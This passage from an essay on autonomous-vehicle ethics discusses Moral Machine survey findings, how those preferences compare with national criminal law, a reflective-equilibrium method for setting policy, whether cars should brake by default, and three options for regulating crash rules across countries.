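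Hölzer read the supplement correctly, but its table accidentally reverses the two figures. Paulo and colleagues explain this in an endnote and say that Bigman confirmed it to them. The other results fit the correction. In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues point out that the new wording made equal treatment less attractive, and that support for it fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. A fall from 39.7% to 17.9% is within that range. On Hölzer's reading, support would have risen by 42 points even though the option had become less attractive.

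Awad and colleagues also had their own unpublished data. After the 13 dilemmas, users saw their apparent preferences on nine sliders, which they could adjust, with the middle position meaning that both sides should be treated equally. Among 585,531 users, the preferences for saving people, more lives, the young and the law-abiding remained strong. Only the preference for high social status was replaced by a preference for equal treatment. But the sliders started near each user's earlier answers, and Paulo and colleagues suggest that some people may have left them there to appear consistent.

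The corrected 81.6% is therefore evidence that people, or at least Americans who answer online surveys, really do prefer to save more lives. Bigman and Gray asked about "many" and "few" without saying where anyone stood, so the result does not show that respondents would send a car onto a footpath to save more people.

### Do preferences follow the law?

A comparison with criminal law suggests that local preferences don't follow local law, at least on whether to save the larger group. The ranking below comes from The Truth About Cars. Places with a weak preference still favour the larger group, but by less than elsewhere.

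| Country | Preference for saving more lives | May a driver kill a bystander to save several people? |
|---|---|---|
| France | Strongest | Probably |
| Israel | Among the strongest | The code leaves room for a defence; most rabbis say no |
| United Kingdom | Among the strongest | Not in English law if death is practically certain |
| Canada | Among the strongest | Very doubtful |
| United States | Among the strongest | Depends on the state |
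| China | Among the weakest | Not on the prevailing view |
| Japan | Weakest | Yes, on the prevailing theory |

France and China fit the idea that public opinion follows law, but Japan and Britain contradict it. Japan has one of the most permissive codes in this comparison and the weakest preference for saving the greater number of people. The clusters do not match legal systems either, since Germany and the United States are in the same cluster although their lawyers disagree sharply about whether lives may be added up.

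Answers correlate better with broader features of a society, such as economic inequality and the rule of law. In more unequal countries, people showed a stronger preference for sparing those of high status. This correlation doesn't show what causes the preference, and it would be perverse to program cars to favour the rich in the most unequal countries.

The arguments for local rules can conflict. A car in England that obeyed English criminal law would protect the walker on the footpath, while one that reflected British answers to the Moral Machine survey might not. Anyone who defends local variation has to decide which the car should follow.

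The philosopher John Harris would ignore the survey, which he compares to asking people whether they would prefer the world to be flat. Paulo and colleagues reply that laws change, often because the public wants them to, so a preference is not immoral merely because it conflicts with current law. They concede that majorities can be dangerous. If 70% of a population were old and voted for cars to spare the old, the result would deserve little respect. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine's designers, has said that the team included social status and fitness partly to make clear that nobody, including policymakers, should follow the findings blindly.

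### Combining opinion, theory and rights

In *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Paulo and Kirchmair (2025) want public opinion to count but not to decide the matter alone. They adapt a procedure called "collective reflective equilibrium in practice", which the philosophers Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane developed from an idea of John Rawls. In Rawls's version, a person adjusts general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. The collective version uses the judgements of a whole population to work towards a policy. *Goodness behind a wheel*, a 2026 study of moral judgement in traffic simulations, describes a wider group of "hybrid" methods that combine lay intuitions with expert judgement.

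According to Hölzer, the method starts with surveys and filters out preferences that result from bias or a badly designed question. It then compares the remaining preferences with the main moral theories. A policy gains more support the more closely it reflects public preferences and fits the theories. Paulo and Kirchmair add human rights as a tie-breaker when the result is unclear.

They use age to illustrate the method. The Moral Machine found a strong preference for the young, but 61.1% of Bigman and Gray's second sample chose equal treatment. Utilitarians would tend to favour the young, who have more years to live, while Kantians reject any ranking by personal features. Because opinion and theory are both divided, the method relies on the right not to suffer discrimination, which means the car must ignore age.

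The method works less well in the country road case. Public opinion favours saving more lives, though the surveys left out bystanders. A utilitarian would swerve, while a Kantian would object to sacrificing the walker. Human rights law, the method's tie-breaker, rules out a choice based on who the three people are but doesn't clearly settle whether two of them outweigh one. Hölzer objects more generally that human rights may exclude bad options without identifying a single correct one. He also complains that the method doesn't specify how much weight to give opinion and theory.

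Paulo and Kirchmair suggest using regional human rights when the surveys come from one region. That could produce local rules, since a European court and the UN committee might disagree about a law requiring the swerve. But they do not discuss whether cars should then come in national versions. Hölzer raises that question without answering it, although he holds that policymakers must take account of different cultures.

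The book ends with several rules for regulators, including that cars should reduce risk, ignore people's personal features, save as many people as they can, obey traffic law, and intervene or kill deliberately as little as possible. On the country road, saving the greatest number favours the swerve, while the rules on traffic law and intervention favour braking. Paulo and Kirchmair treat risk reduction as the overarching principle, but reducing total risk can increase the risk to an individual walker.

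### Is braking a good default?

Hölzer thinks that these rules together support braking. He argues that evasive steering is uncertain, that most dilemmas would arise because somebody broke the law, and that a car should not endanger law-abiding people to save those who caused the danger.

The argument about fault has two weaknesses. Hölzer writes that Moral Machine participants' preference for sparing the law-abiding was as prominent as their preference for sparing the young, but the figures are 0.35 for the law-abiding and 0.49 for the young. Braking also doesn't always protect people who obey the law. If a cyclist is riding lawfully in the car's lane and a jaywalker is standing in the next one, braking in lane endangers the cyclist.

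A small study gives Hölzer more support. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that "equal treatment" is too vague to program. A car can ignore personal characteristics by staying on course, choosing at random or alternating between victims, and the method affects who dies. They gave 102 participants nine dilemmas with one person on each side. Participants chose the impartial option 76% of the time when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant a random choice and 61% when it meant alternation. They generally supported impartiality except on age, where 59% of answers across the three methods favoured saving the child.

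The cars in that study had faulty brakes, so the result is better evidence for staying in lane than for braking. It also doesn't cover choices between groups of different sizes. Still, it suggests that many people would accept a car that stays in its lane when it has no other reason to choose between two strangers.

Braking without exceptions is a poor rule, however. Suppose two people are standing in the lane and the hard shoulder beside it looks empty. The car estimates a 1% chance that a hidden person is there, a 50% chance of killing anyone it hits, and a 2% chance of losing control and killing somebody. Steering onto the shoulder would then cause 0.025 expected deaths. If braking would cause 0.64, as on the country road, it is about twenty-five times as dangerous. The UN conditions for evasive steering would allow the car to leave its lane here, and so should any sensible default. Hölzer's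 reasoning also permits this, because he defends braking only until engineers can manage the uncertainty.

Stopping can also be the wrong response. A car waiting at a red light may detect a lorry that is about to hit it from behind. If the junction ahead is clear, the car should pull forward into it, even though this breaks a traffic rule.

In other cases braking is impossible. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* recounts how a truck lost its brakes on a hill in Ithaca, New York, in 2014. The driver had to choose between hitting construction workers and hitting a café. He chose the café, and a bartender died. An automated truck whose default is to brake would have no instruction for that situation. Its designers need a second rule, such as staying on the road unless the truck can reach a place without people. In Ithaca, that rule would have sent the truck towards the workers instead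 of the café.

Paulo and colleagues describe a different problem, in which a car will kill a mother and her child if it stays on course but could steer to either side and kill only one of them. They suggest choosing at random between the two paths that save someone. This puts no bystander at risk, since both people are already in danger, and most legal systems in this comparison would accept saving at least one.

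Braking by default is hardest to defend when there is a crowd in the lane. If ten people were standing in the lane on the country road and the car would hit all or none of them, braking would cause 3.2 expected deaths, compared with 0.45 for swerving into the walker. Detection errors could justify braking only if more than about 86% of such alarms were false, compared with about 30% for two people. Hölzer's engineering argument is therefore good for small groups but weakens as the group grows. A manufacturer that still brakes for ten people needs a legal or moral reason to protect the walker, and has to accept that several people may die as a result.

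With these exceptions, the default is that the car brakes if braking helps. It may also steer, or drive on, if the new path is clear of people to a required level of confidence. It does not drive at anyone who was not already in its way. If it cannot avoid everyone in its path, it may steer to reduce the number it hits, provided that it hits only people it would have hit anyway.

### Three policies

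Under full local variation, every country could write its own rule. This gives legislatures the most freedom and suits a country with a firm legal position, such as Germany. But it gives manufacturers little help in countries whose law doesn't address the question, and it requires them to test every version and every switch between versions.

One global rule would avoid the switching, but German law would forbid a rule that required cars to minimise expected deaths. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*, an annotated version of a 2016 study by Bonnefon and colleagues, also warns that requiring cars to minimise harm could increase deaths, because people might put off buying a safer car if it would sacrifice them.

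In the invented town from the discussion of programming in advance, human drivers kill eight people a year, cars that always brake kill three, and cars that minimise expected deaths kill 2.4. If the stricter requirement delayed automated cars by one year, five more people would die in that year than if cars that always brake were introduced without the delay. The cars that minimise expected deaths would then need more than eight years to make up for those deaths.

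A global rule that required braking would cause less legal trouble, because no criminal code in this comparison obliges a driver to kill a bystander, though American juries might still hold a manufacturer liable for not swerving. A global rule would also be slow to change, which matters because, as Paulo and colleagues point out, rules suited to roads full of human drivers may be wrong once most cars drive themselves, since people will then judge automated cars by a different standard.

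The third policy is a common minimum with limited local additions. The minimum could contain the ban on ranking people by personal characteristics, the rule that a car may not put its occupants ahead of people outside, and the revised braking default. A country could add to it only through a published law that engineers can test, and could not remove the protection for bystanders. For example, France might let a car steer away from three people in the roadway towards two others also in the roadway, while Germany might require it to brake in a straight line.

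| | Full local variation | One global rule | Common minimum with additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides about people who share a danger | Each country | International negotiators | Each country, within limits |
| Protection for a walker on a footpath | Changes at the border | The same everywhere | The same everywhere |
| If local law is silent | The manufacturer chooses | The global rule applies | The minimum applies |
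| Testing | Every version and every switch | One version | A few versions |
| Main weakness | Errors, and gaps that companies fill | Hard to agree on and to revise | Prevents a country from requiring the swerve |

Limiting countries to a choice of two settings could greatly reduce testing. In the earlier example, five national versions needed 90,000 simulations, including those for switches between versions. With two settings, the same method would need 24,000.

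The common minimum seems the best of the three, mainly because it requires no country to accept conduct that its criminal law forbids. But it isn't neutral, because it applies the German view of bystanders in countries whose voters might prefer fewer deaths, and the people killed as a result would be those standing in the road. A country that objected could stay out and approve vehicles under its own rules. Its parliament would then have to state openly how many lives justify steering at a bystander, which no legislature in this comparison has yet done.
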